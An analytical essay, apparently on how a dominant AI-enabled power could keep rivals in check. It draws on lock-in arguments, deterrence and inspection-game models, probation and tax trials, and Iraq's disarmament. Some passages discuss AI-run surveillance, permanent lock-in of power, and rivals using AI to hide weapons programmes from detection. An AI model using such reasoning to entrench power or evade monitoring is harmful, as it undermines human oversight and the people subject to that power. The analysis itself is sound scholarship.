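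MacAskill also describes a dictatorship that needs no surveillance because it designs its citizens, most of them AI systems, to support it. Its ruler would have almost no need for monitoring or concessions at home. But deciding what every new mind wants goes well beyond deterrence, and the ruler would still have to watch for anyone else designing minds.

### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

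A ruler may not need all of these advantages at the start. MacAskill argues that a government able to secure its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The argument requires the risk of losing power to keep falling from one period to the next. A ruler with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period has only a 35 per cent chance of staying in power for ten periods, which together last 10,230 years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the chance of staying in power forever is about 81 per cent.

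Resources in space could also make a lead permanent. MacAskill's follow-up essay, *How to make the future better*, suggests that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources in the solar system. That might give it a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, enough to outgrow all its rivals without military action.

In a Forethought podcast from November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider a nearer possibility, that the United States could use dominance in rocket launches to lock rivals out of space. They discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to exclude them but hold back from using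 it. It would then spend less on punishing rivals but still have to pay for the rockets and their defences.

MacAskill's other route to stability is lasting defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found an answer. Once no important technology remained to be invented, the advantage could last, and whoever first settled a star system might keep it indefinitely. An interview on war in space by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives part of the reason. Someone in the Andromeda galaxy who aims a laser at the Milky Way sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The laser could still hit a star, whose path is predictable, but anything that moves deliberately would probably be somewhere else. This protection depends on distance,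 so it offers little to rivals that share a planet.

Defence-dominance could reduce the forces a ruler needs to hold its territory, but it also protects everyone else's. A reader of MacAskill's summary of his essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether several undying AI institutions with conflicting values would fight until one destroyed the rest. Strong defences might prevent that, but they would leave power stably divided among institutions that could not punish each other.

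Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that if a distant civilisation began to inflict suffering on an enormous scale, the rest might be unable to punish or even stop it. Other disasters, such as an experiment that set off destruction spreading at the speed of light, would leave nobody to carry out the punishment. The essay therefore proposes superintelligent surveillance of every spacecraft sent to settle a new system. A ruler in this position could keep smaller forces only by putting more resources into monitoring, and the monitoring would have to start before anyone had done anything wrong.

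### When the threat is credible and the army is still expensive

Suppose every rival knows that an AI will punish all the defiance it detects. The chance of punishment, *p*, is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the ruler then acts. If a human government detects half of all defiance and punishes 40 per cent of what it detects, *p* is 20 per cent. An AI that always acts could achieve the same *p* by detecting only a fifth of all defiance, so perfect resolve does somewhat reduce the monitoring needed.

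That saving disappears when a single missed violation could be ruinous. Finnveden and colleagues want their institution to watch for dangers of this kind, such as weapons of mass destruction and a rival of equal strength. Catching a fifth of secret weapons programmes may deter most people from starting one, but the institution has to detect nearly all of the few that start anyway, however credible its threats are.

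Similarly, an AI that scrapped its forces to save money would be just as determined to punish but would no longer have the means.

*AGI and Lock-in* answers the objection about expense by arguing that even constant surveillance of everyone would take only a small fraction of what an economy full of AI systems could produce. This may well be true, but it shows only that a dominant institution could afford its standing cost, not that credible threats would lower that cost. An economy ten times the size of the world's in 2022 could spend 2 per cent of its output on surveillance without much strain. But that would be about 20 trillion dollars a year, roughly nine times what all governments spent on their armed forces in 2022, and the institution would have to spend it even in years when nobody defied it.

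## How little force can restrain many rivals

Besides paying for surveillance, a dominant power has to maintain forces, and the amount it needs depends on how many rivals it might have to punish at once. If everyone believes its threats, it might need only enough to punish one rival at a time.

### Ten rivals and one punishment

Suppose a dominant power faces ten rivals but can punish only one. Each rival gains 10 by defying the power and loses 50 if the power punishes it. When several defy, the power punishes one of them at random.

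| Rivals that defy | Risk of punishment for each | Expected loss | Gain from defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17% | 8.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 10 |

If all ten rivals defy the power, each expects to lose 5 and gain 10, so none has a reason to stop. If all ten comply, a rival that defied alone would lose 50 to gain 10, so they continue to comply. Both situations are stable, even though the power's forces and the rivals' aims are the same in each. A rival does better to defy if it expects more than four others to do so, and to comply if it expects fewer than four.

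The power punishes one rival when all ten defy and none when they all comply, so larger forces could lead to less punishment. If it could punish three rivals, each would face a 30 per cent risk and expect to lose 15 if all ten defied, so they would all comply and the power would punish nobody. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) make this argument about crime in *The dynamics of deterrence*, concluding that making punishment more likely can reduce the total amount of it by tipping a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance, as long as potential offenders are sufficiently deterrable.

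A temporary increase in forces may be enough. Kleiman (2009) points out in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* that compliance can last after the extra capacity has gone. In the example, the power could borrow enough forces to punish three rivals, wait until everyone complied, and then go back to having enough to punish one. But if the rivals came to expect widespread defiance again, they would have good reason to join in.

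The rivals could also lead one another into defiance. Kleiman describes two men, Al and Bob, who would each lose $10 by obeying a rule and $15 if punished for breaking it. The authorities can punish only one of them. Al chooses first, knowing that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, because an even chance of losing $15 is better than a certain loss of $10. So both break it. The ten rivals would all defy the power for the same reason if they chose in turn, in full view of one another, and the power waited until all ten had chosen before punishing one.

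### Announcing who comes first

The power can prevent this without any extra forces by publishing a list of its rivals and promising to punish whichever defier stands highest on it. The rival at the top faces certain punishment if it defies, whatever the others do, so it complies. The second rival can predict this and knows the power will still have its one punishment available, so it complies too. The same reasoning continues down to the tenth. Kleiman notes that in theory the list could be any length.

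*Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) proves a similar result for a government that can seize money from only a few of the people who owe it tax. If the government chooses among defaulters at random, the result may be that everyone pays or that nobody does. If it announces in advance the order in which it will pursue them, and everyone is able to pay, the only rational outcome is for everyone to pay.

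A power can also promise to punish whoever defies first. The American programme Operation Ceasefire did something similar by publicly giving police priority to gang killings in the order they happened, so that no gang would want to start a war. Chassang and colleagues report that its success varied. The promise works best when rivals act one at a time, since it is hard to apply to several that defy on the same day.

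The tenth rival on a fixed list has to trust the nine above it to reason correctly. When Chassang and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory, announcing an order increased payments only if players received updates on their place in the list as others paid. The updates reduced players' need to guess what everyone above them would do. A dominant power would probably also do better if its rivals could watch one another comply.

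The same researchers tested a version of the list in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, on 13,432 people who had missed a property tax payment in early 2021 (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024, *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*). The district could order only about 400 seizures from bank accounts a month, because each one required work by lawyers and banks. The researchers randomly divided the debtors into two groups. In one, the district threatened most debtors at once, as it usually did. In the other, it gave the 400 highest-ranked debtors a deadline, on average six weeks away, and promised to seize the money if they missed it. As people paid, others moved up to take their places.

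Over five months the district ordered 533 seizures in the group with the list and 531 in the group without it. It collected 9.2 per cent more tax from the group with the list, or 7.5 per cent more after correcting for a few large payments, and sent that group about a third as many notices and legal warnings.

This is good evidence that announcing the order of enforcement makes limited capacity more effective. But the district still needed more than 500 seizures, so punishment did not become rare. Debtors who learned they were near the bottom of the list also became slightly less likely to pay, presumably because they felt safe for the time being. Formal legal warnings, which the district enforced only weakly, worked about as well as a place at the top, so debtors were not simply calculating their risk as the model assumes.

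### Rivals that defy anyway

The reasoning down the list stops working at a rival that the power cannot deter. Suppose the two rivals at the top would each gain 60 from defiance and lose 50 if punished. Both defy. The power uses its only punishment on one of them, and the other eight rivals, expecting this, defy too. To restrain the eight, the power must be able to punish three rivals, so that it still has one punishment left after dealing with the top two. With *k* rivals it cannot deter, it must be able to punish *k* + 1.

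A dominant power needs less force if it knows which two rivals will defy it regardless and ranks them last for punishment. The ability to punish one rival then restrains the other eight, although one of the two that defy goes unpunished. Chassang and colleagues recommend this kind of ranking for collecting taxes, starting with people who owe a lot and are likely to pay. A tax office can write off a bad debt, but a dominant power may be unable to ignore its most stubborn rival, because the rival with the most to gain from defiance may well be the one trying to overtake it.

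Often the power won't know which rivals are stubborn. Suppose each of the ten rivals has an independent one-in-five chance of being impossible to deter, and the power can punish only one. An ordinary rival complies if its risk of punishment is above 20 per cent. The eighth rival faces a 21 per cent chance that all seven above it will comply and leave the punishment for it, so it complies if it is ordinary. For the ninth, the chance is only 17 per cent, so it defies. If the power could punish two rivals, even the tenth would face a 44 per cent risk and comply if ordinary. With two stubborn rivals on average, the *k* + 1 rule suggests that the power needs to be able to punish three. Two is enough here because ordinary rivals can be deterred by much less than certain punishment.

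In a large group, however, the capacity to punish has to grow with the number of people who won't or can't comply. In Chassang and colleagues' model, if one debtor in ten can't pay and the government can seize money from one in twenty, only debtors in roughly the first half of its priority list pay.

Data on water pollution in the United States also show that it takes far fewer resources to threaten those who usually comply. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings*, estimate that an additional sanction prevents ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at polluters who seldom break the rules. The difference arises because regulators rarely have to act on the threat against these polluters, and so need few resources to maintain it, not because these polluters fear punishment more than others do.

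### Probation in Hawaii and in four other states

Kleiman thought a probation programme in Hawaii showed that concentrated enforcement could work in practice. Offenders on probation stay out of prison as long as they follow certain rules, such as not taking drugs. Under ordinary probation, officers often lacked the time to report violations, and courts often lacked the time to deal with them, so many went unpunished until a judge sent the offender to prison for months or years.

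Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, began in October 2004 under Judge Steven Alm. He warned probationers in open court that every violation would have consequences. At first they took about six random drug tests a month, compared with one scheduled test on ordinary probation. Anyone who failed or missed a test usually had a hearing within 72 hours and typically spent a few days in jail. The programme also made punishing much easier, because officers reported violations on a two-page form and hearings averaged less than seven minutes.

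HOPE started with 35 people and grew to 1,500 over four years. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, explain that it had to expand slowly because the court could punish every violation only if most people already in the programme were following the rules. In the pilot, positive drug tests fell by more than 80 per cent in the first three months, and missed appointments by more than two thirds. Participants' arrest rate was less than half that of similar offenders on ordinary probation, and they spent about a third as many days in prison. They spent about the same number of days in jail for probation violations, but in shorter, more frequent stays.

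After the first month or two, a HOPE probationer took less effort to supervise than an ordinary one. The programme cost about $1,400 more per person each year, mostly for drug treatment, and saved more than $6,000 by reducing imprisonment. But 22 per cent of participants violated the rules at least three times in their first year, so the court still needed substantial capacity for people whom short jail stays did not deter.

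The pilot did not assign people to HOPE at random, but Hawken and Kleiman report that a randomised trial with several judges produced very similar results. They warned, though, that other places might not achieve the same coordination between courts, police and probation officers. Kleiman was also evaluating a programme that fitted his own theory.

A larger trial followed in 2012 in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Researchers randomly assigned 743 people to a programme modelled on HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates such programmes, the two groups showed no significant difference in arrests or new convictions across the four sites. The HOPE group had significantly more probation violations. Its members were less likely to fail a drug test after a year, but only 149 people across the two groups took that test.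 CrimeSolutions rates the programme ineffective.

More frequent testing probably explains some of the extra violations, since more tests catch more of them, but it can't explain why arrests did not fall. Poor execution is also an incomplete explanation. Some sites were slow to hold hearings or accepted low-risk offenders, but every site met a 60 per cent standard on at least nine of the programme's eleven main elements. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues conclude in the final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), that HOPE worked as well as ordinary probation but no better, and that its median cost over six months was significantly higher.

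The replication is the better guide to what would happen elsewhere, because it covered four places that ran ordinary probation in different ways. It weakens the claim that making punishment certain reliably tips a group into compliance, but it doesn't refute the reasoning about the ten rivals, since both trials evaluated testing, warnings and treatment together. The Lima trial tests concentration more directly because it held the number of seizures almost constant.

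Research on crime casts some doubt on using a heavier punishment instead of a list. In the example, raising the harm from 50 to just over 100 would make all ten rivals comply, because even a 10 per cent risk would then outweigh the gain. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in his 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found far more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Judges in Hawaii likewise found that longer jail terms reduced drug use no more than shorter ones.

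Almost all of Nagin's evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of getting caught, rather than the chance of punishment afterwards. It therefore supports spending on detection more than building a reputation for never letting anyone off. Governments may also differ from offenders, whom Hawken and Kleiman describe as often reckless and impulsive. A government has advisers and time to think, and may take a small risk of a disastrous war very seriously.

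### Punishment in groups that stay together

People may also need to punish one another less once they have learned what to expect. Economists Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). Participants could put tokens into a pot that benefited the whole group, or keep them and still benefit from what others put in. In some groups, they could also punish one another by deducting tokens.

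In earlier, shorter experiments, groups that could punish often earned less than groups that could not, because the punishments cost more than the extra cooperation brought in. When Gächter and his colleagues kept the same groups together for 50 rounds, cooperation rose, punishment became less necessary, and the groups that could punish ended up earning much more. Gächter told Live Science that in the long run punishment is "very rarely needed" (Bryner, *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*).

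The experiment supports the idea that punishment can become rare while the threat of it still works better than HOPE does. But earnings fell sharply in the final round, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. Some people free-rode in the hope of escaping punishment, and others punished without fear of retaliation, much as the chain store's reputation loses its value in the last town. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also object that the experiment restricted how participants could punish one another. Rival states have no such restrictions and may retaliate. Participants also didn't have to maintain an army between rounds to be able to punish, so the experiment shows how the cost of enforcement falls but leaves out the cost of staying ready to enforce.

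### Rivals that can ally, arm or grow

Listing rivals in the order they will be punished deters them only if each acts alone. The rival at the top loses 40 by defying, because it gains 10 and loses 50. But its defiance uses up the dominant power's only punishment, so the other nine can defy safely and gain 10 each, or 90 in total. If the nine together paid the first rival 45, each of the ten would come out 5 ahead.

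The rivals would have a commitment problem of their own, since the nine might refuse to pay once the danger had passed. A lasting alliance could help them overcome it. Against rivals that fully trust one another, the power would need to be able to punish three of the ten, so that their combined loss of 150 exceeded their combined gain of 100. It needed the same capacity without a list, so the list would not reduce the force required. Against 100 such rivals, it would need the capacity to punish 21. If the 100 acted separately, a list could restrain them even if the power could punish only one.

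Rivals can also help one another without an alliance. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) analyses a defender with two challengers, one of which makes a demand only after the other has upset the existing order. In the model, a cautious challenger fights only if it expects the other to join in, so a defender strong enough for one opponent may end up facing both. Zagare thinks this is harder to analyse than two unrelated disputes, which are unlikely to break out at the same time, or two allies that act as one. He gives the example of the United States in 1939, which feared war with both Germany and Japan.

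Probationers could do none of this, and they could not arm themselves against the court either. The same jail cell can hold any probationer, but a state can make itself harder to punish by building up its forces. A dominant power that keeps enough force to punish "one rival" therefore needs enough to punish the strongest, and it has to add more as that rival grows stronger. Even if it needs only one such force, that force might be enormously expensive.

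The court was also easier to trust than a dominant power. One probationer, interviewed in jail, called Alm tough but fair and said, "You know where you stand." He knew from the rules what would happen if he obeyed, and his probation would eventually end. If a dominant power keeps a rival at the top of its list after the rival has complied, the rival has no court to appeal to.

If a dominant power disarmed its rivals one by one, those at the bottom of the list could also use the delay to build weapons. The people who waited up to four years to enter HOPE did not become more powerful than the court while they waited. Rivals at the top of the list could rearm later, whereas taxpayers in Lima owed nothing more once they had paid. The power would therefore have to keep watching the rivals it had already disarmed while it threatened the next one.

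## Whether monitoring stays costly when punishment is rare

The threat of punishment does little to deter disarmed rivals who expect to cheat unnoticed, even if they firmly believe that the dominant power would punish a violation it detected. Credible threats can make punishment rare, but it is less clear that they let the dominant power monitor less.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, partly to work out how to verify compliance with arms control agreements. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch a violation that the other side has a reason to commit. Von Stengel (2014) notes in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the same mathematics applies to tax auditing and fare evasion.

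### Inspecting one year in five

Suppose a rival has promised not to build a weapon. Each year it either complies or cheats, and the dominant power either inspects or doesn't. An inspection lowers the power's payoff by 1 and always finds cheating in time to stop it. Undetected cheating lowers the power's payoff by 20.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Power inspects | Power −1, rival 0 | Power −1, rival −40 |
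| Power does not inspect | Power 0, rival 0 | Power −20, rival +10 |

Neither side can settle into a fixed habit. If the power always inspected, the rival would always comply, and the power could then save money by staying at home. If it always stayed at home, the rival would cheat. In equilibrium both sides act at random, each at a rate that makes the other's two choices equally good. If *i* is the chance of an inspection, the rival is indifferent between cheating and complying when

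10(1 − *i*) = 40*i*,

so the power inspects 20 per cent of the time. The power is indifferent when the 1 it spends on an inspection equals the 20 it loses from undetected cheating multiplied by the chance of cheating, so the rival cheats 5 per cent of the time. The power loses 1 a year on average, of which 0.2 pays for inspections and 0.8 comes from cheating that it misses. It catches the rival about once a century.

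If the power can commit to inspecting in 21 per cent of years, chosen at random, a rival that cheats expects to lose 0.5, so it complies. The power then suffers no cheating and never has to punish anyone. This credibility cuts its average loss by about four fifths, from 1 to 0.21, but its spending on inspections rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21.

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this kind of commitment leadership, because the inspector announces its strategy first and the other side responds. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a player who can commit to a random strategy in this way does at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment. But this commitment is hard to keep. Once the rival complies every year, each inspection looks like a waste of money, and a government looking for savings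 will be tempted to skip a few. If it does, a rival that can count the inspections will eventually notice.

Von Stengel analyses what happens when the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. Let *n* be the number of years, *m* the number of inspections and *b* the penalty as a multiple of the gain from cheating. In the simplest version, the rival plans one violation and the inspector loses whatever the rival gains. The rival can then expect the following share of the gain from a successful violation:

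C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* years out of *n*. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, *b* is 4. The table applies the formula to ten years.

| Inspections in ten years | Rival's expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 |

The best schedule is the same whether the rival plans one violation or several, and whether or not it has already got away with some, so an inspector can plan its visits without knowing either. Von Stengel also finds that if the inspector can commit to this schedule, the rival obeys as long as inspections remain and is free to cheat after the last one. A power that hopes to stay dominant indefinitely therefore has to keep paying for inspections.

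### Rare inspections and heavy penalties

The power could inspect less often if it threatened a larger penalty. The inspection rate it needs is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If it raises the penalty from 40 to 990, the rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and its yearly spending on inspections falls from 0.2 to 0.01.

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) adds up three kinds of loss to society: the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. If offenders care only about the average penalty they can expect, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money, because the state needs fewer police and courts. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours an almost negligible chance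 of conviction combined with an enormous penalty. In 1965, American governments spent about $3.2 billion on police, prosecution and courts and about $1 billion on prisons and other punishments, so there was more to save on catching and convicting people than on punishing them.

Becker did not think the limiting case described real offenders. He cited evidence that they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, which in his theory means they like taking risks. If they do, the best policy keeps a substantial chance of conviction.

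A heavier penalty also helps the power only if it can commit to an inspection policy. Without commitment, the rival's rate of cheating depends on what inspections cost the power, so it stays at 5 per cent even when the penalty is 990. The power inspects less, misses more of the cheating, and still loses 1 a year.

Even with commitment, heavy penalties create problems when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose one inspection in ten wrongly finds a compliant rival guilty. The power then has to inspect 21.7 per cent of the time if the penalty is 40, or 1.1 per cent if it is 990. Among 100 rivals that all comply, the lighter penalty falls wrongly on about two a year. The heavier one falls wrongly on about one every nine years, but does slightly more harm in total and may destroy that rival. People may also refuse to impose such a heavy penalty. Becker mentions juries that are unwilling to convict,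 and a government may be just as unwilling to start a war over an ambiguous photograph. If rivals expect the government to hesitate, the threat is no longer credible.

The economist George Stigler raised a related objection in his reply to Becker, *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). An enforcement agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody minded how many innocent people it convicted. But he observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because people then gain less by obeying the law.

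Stigler also pointed out that people who already face the worst punishment for a small offence have no reason to avoid a larger one. A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars might as well take 5,000. Suppose the dominant power threatens a penalty of 990 for any violation, large or small, and inspects 1.5 per cent of the time. A rival that would gain 10 from a small secret laboratory would lose 5 on average by building one, so it doesn't. But a full arsenal that would bring it 200 is worth 182 on average after allowing for the risk of being caught, so it builds that instead.

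The power has to inspect about 17 per cent of the time to deter the arsenal. At that rate, a penalty of about 50 deters the laboratory, so the power can keep its heaviest threat for the worst violation. If the penalty for a small violation were the overthrow of the government, a ruler caught committing one might decide to finish the weapon as quickly as possible. The amount of monitoring the power needs therefore depends largely on the most dangerous thing a rival could gain.

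### Punishing rivals that have obeyed

If a threat deters everyone, anyone who is still punished has complied. The power may realise this and have to punish them anyway.

In a 1984 article about cartels, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained why firms may carry out a punishment even when nobody has cheated. The members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep prices high, but none of them can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats and also when customers happen to buy less. In Green and Porter's model, the firms agree that if the price drops below a certain level, they will all produce more for a while and earn less. This prospect is enough to prevent cheating, so every price war results from weak demand, and the firms know it. They still fight the price war, because if they excused low prices, each of them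 could cheat and blame the market.

A dominant power is in the same position if it has to judge its rivals by unreliable signs such as satellite pictures and rumours. Suppose the signs look suspicious in 5 per cent of years when a rival complies and 45 per cent of years when it cheats, and that cheating brings a gain of 10. The rival complies if the 40-point difference, multiplied by the punishment, exceeds 10, so the punishment has to be greater than 25. With ten such rivals, all complying, the power will punish one about every two years. If the signs looked suspicious in only 1 per cent of years when a rival complied and 90 per cent of years when it cheated, a punishment of just over 11 would be enough, and the power would punish a complying rival about once a decade.

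Padró i Miquel and Yared (2010), in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, apply similar reasoning to governments that rely on a local ruler to prevent riots, raids or terrorism. The government can't see how hard the ruler is trying, and some disturbances break out despite his best efforts. It also can't commit in advance to rewarding him or sending in troops. Even so, its best available policy includes repeated military interventions, which harm both sides but give the ruler a reason to keep trying. A government will use very harsh force only if it expects cooperation to resume soon, so harsher interventions have to be shorter.

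Padró i Miquel and Yared give the Roman, British and Ottoman empires as examples of indirect control. Rome expected its client kings to deal with minor raids themselves, but a distant emperor would have found it hard to tell a negligent king from an unlucky one. If Rome judged its clients by results, it would occasionally have had to march against a loyal one. An empire's recurring small wars are therefore weak evidence that its subjects doubted its threats, but they show that credible threats eliminate punishment only where the dominant power can see clearly who has obeyed.

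### Arming in secret

Poor monitoring is more dangerous when the violation could change the balance of power. In Powell's model of preventive war, a rival's strength grows whatever anyone does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power happen because a state decides to invest in its military. If a dominant power can see that decision, its threat of preventive war deters the investment and the two states stay at peace.

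When a state can arm in secret, it may try to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its opponent knows this and may attack without clear evidence. A few additions to the inspection game example show how. Suppose a rival loses 2 by building a weapon and gains 12 once it is finished, for a net gain of 10. If attacked, the rival loses 38 when it isn't arming and 40 when it is. The dominant power loses 20 if the rival finishes the weapon but 8 if it attacks first, so it attacks whenever it finds a weapons programme.

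If the power has more than a one-in-five chance of finding a programme, the rival doesn't start one and there is no war. If the chance is only one in ten, a rival that expected an attack only if the power found proof would gain 5 on average by arming, so it would arm. The power knows this. When it sees nothing, it can't tell an obedient rival from one that has hidden its work, and it gains by attacking if it thinks the chance of a hidden weapon is above 8/20, or 40 per cent.

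In equilibrium, the rival arms often enough to keep the power's suspicion at exactly that level, and the power attacks often enough to make the rival indifferent between arming and complying. The table compares this case with one where the power loses only 2 by attacking.

| Cost of attacking | Chance that the rival arms | Chance of attack when the power sees nothing | Share of those attacks that hit an unarmed rival |
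|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 71% | 60% |
| 2 | 11% | 71% | 90% |

These invented numbers make war far more common than it is, but the comparison between the rows matches a result from Debs and Monteiro's own model. They prove that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against countries that are not arming. A power that can win easily needs only slight suspicion to attack, and most rivals under slight suspicion are not arming.

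This is a serious problem for the argument that dominance can be cheap. The rival never doubts that the power will punish a programme it discovers, but war still breaks out because the power can't reliably tell whether the rival is obeying and may attack one that is.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Debs and Monteiro's main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. UN inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons over the next seven years. But Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. Until 1995 it also denied having made biological weapons, which gave inspectors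 good reason to doubt its other statements.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and did not return for almost four years. Throughout this period, American and British aircraft patrolled no-fly zones in the north and south. The official purpose was to protect Kurds and Shia Muslims from Saddam Hussein's forces, but the patrols also kept a force nearby that could punish him.

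In a 2006 study, the economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated what it would have cost the United States to continue this policy from early 2003. They put the present value of all that future spending at nearly $300 billion, or up to $700 billion once they included risks such as a later war. Based on prewar expectations, they estimated that an invasion would cost between $100 billion and $870 billion. An official could therefore have believed that war would be cheaper than watching Iraq indefinitely, which is Powell's argument about the cost of deterrence. That belief would probably have been wrong, since by 2014 the Congressional Research Service put American spending on the war at about $815 billion, not counting Iraqi losses.

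Most of the money spent on containing Iraq went to ships, aircraft and troops, and the inspectors cost very little by comparison. But Iraq let them back in only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The cost of monitoring an unwilling state therefore includes the cost of making it admit inspectors.

The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in the following months and found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up after the invasion to search for banned weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also reported that Saddam hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

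Debs and Monteiro's reasoning fits much of this history. After the September 2001 attacks, American leaders thought a hidden weapons programme could do them far more harm than they had supposed. If the loss from a finished weapon in the example rises from 20 to 40, the suspicion needed to justify an attack falls from 40 to 20 per cent. A quick victory in Afghanistan had also made wars look easy to win.

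However, the inspections of early 2003 should have lowered American suspicion, but they did not stop the war. The political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that American leaders invaded mainly to demonstrate their country's power after the 2001 attacks, and that disarmament would not have satisfied them. If he is right, better detection would have made little difference. Saddam's fear of Iran points to another limit on monitoring. A state may refuse to show one enemy that it is unarmed because a second enemy would find out too.

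### What superhuman detection would change

Advanced AI could make each inspection much cheaper. Becker reports that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of American police costs in the 1960s, and he expected technologies such as wiretapping and computers to reduce the cost of catching offenders. If an inspection in the first example cost 0.1 instead of 1, the power could end the cheating for about 0.02 a year. If the power couldn't commit itself, the rival would still cheat, but only 0.5 per cent of the time, and the power's total loss would fall from 1 to 0.1. The standing cost would fall because inspections were cheaper, even if rivals found the power's threats no more credible.

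With more accurate detection, obedient rivals would also be punished less often. It could matter even more where rivals might arm in secret. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, raising the chance of finding a programme from 10 per cent to just over 20 per cent ends both the arming and the attacks.

But the chance of detection needed to deter a rival depends on what the rival stands to gain. If it would gain 200 from a secret programme that went undetected and still lose 40 if discovered, the dominant power would have to detect 83 per cent of such programmes to deter it. A rival that expected to overtake the dominant power might well value success that highly. It could also use AI to hide its work, so better technology would not necessarily raise the chance of detection.

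An AI can also analyse only the information that somebody has collected. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors were regularly visiting its declared nuclear sites. More intelligent inspectors might have noticed odd purchases or missing scientists, but they would still have needed access to undeclared buildings. Rivals have reasons to refuse such access. In 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. Full access would also show a dominant power where to strike, which would make its promise not to attack harder to believe.

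Even an inspector with complete access, who knows exactly what a rival owns, may have to guess what the rival intends to do with it. The same computers can run a hospital's records or design a weapon, and the same laboratory can make vaccines or pathogens.

Rivals also have to know how good the detection is. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspectors who may raise false alarms and who tell the other side their procedures in advance. Under reasonable assumptions, the other side then complies. But a power that explains how its AI finds hidden laboratories also helps rivals hide them better. If it keeps the method secret, a rival may underestimate the detection and start a programme that the power then has to punish.

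AI might also lower the cost of an attack before it makes detection reliable. If the chance of finding a programme stays at one in ten, cutting the cost of an attack from 8 to 2 makes the rival arm less often. But it also raises the overall chance that the power attacks a rival that has kept its promise not to arm, from 41 to 64 per cent.

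## Whether an AI's threats and promises would be believed

A rival that has kept its promise not to arm still has to trust the dominant power's promise to leave it alone. A superhuman AI could raise *p*, the chance of punishment for defiance, by punishing reliably and with few resources. Some people who study AI hope that software could also lower *q*, the chance of the same harm despite compliance, by proving that it will keep its promises, which governments can't do.

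Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure other countries if it seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They worry that a nuclear-armed state might start a preventive war if it expected the United States to use that advantage to threaten its survival, which they call trampling.

Promises not to trample anyone face two problems. The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold when the country that made it is far stronger. American restraint while other states can hit back is poor evidence of how the United States would act if they couldn't. The type-shift problem is that a government's aims may change, because new leaders take over or because the old ones want more once they can get it. No official has ever held that much power, so rivals may assume the worst.

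### Why good behaviour proves so little

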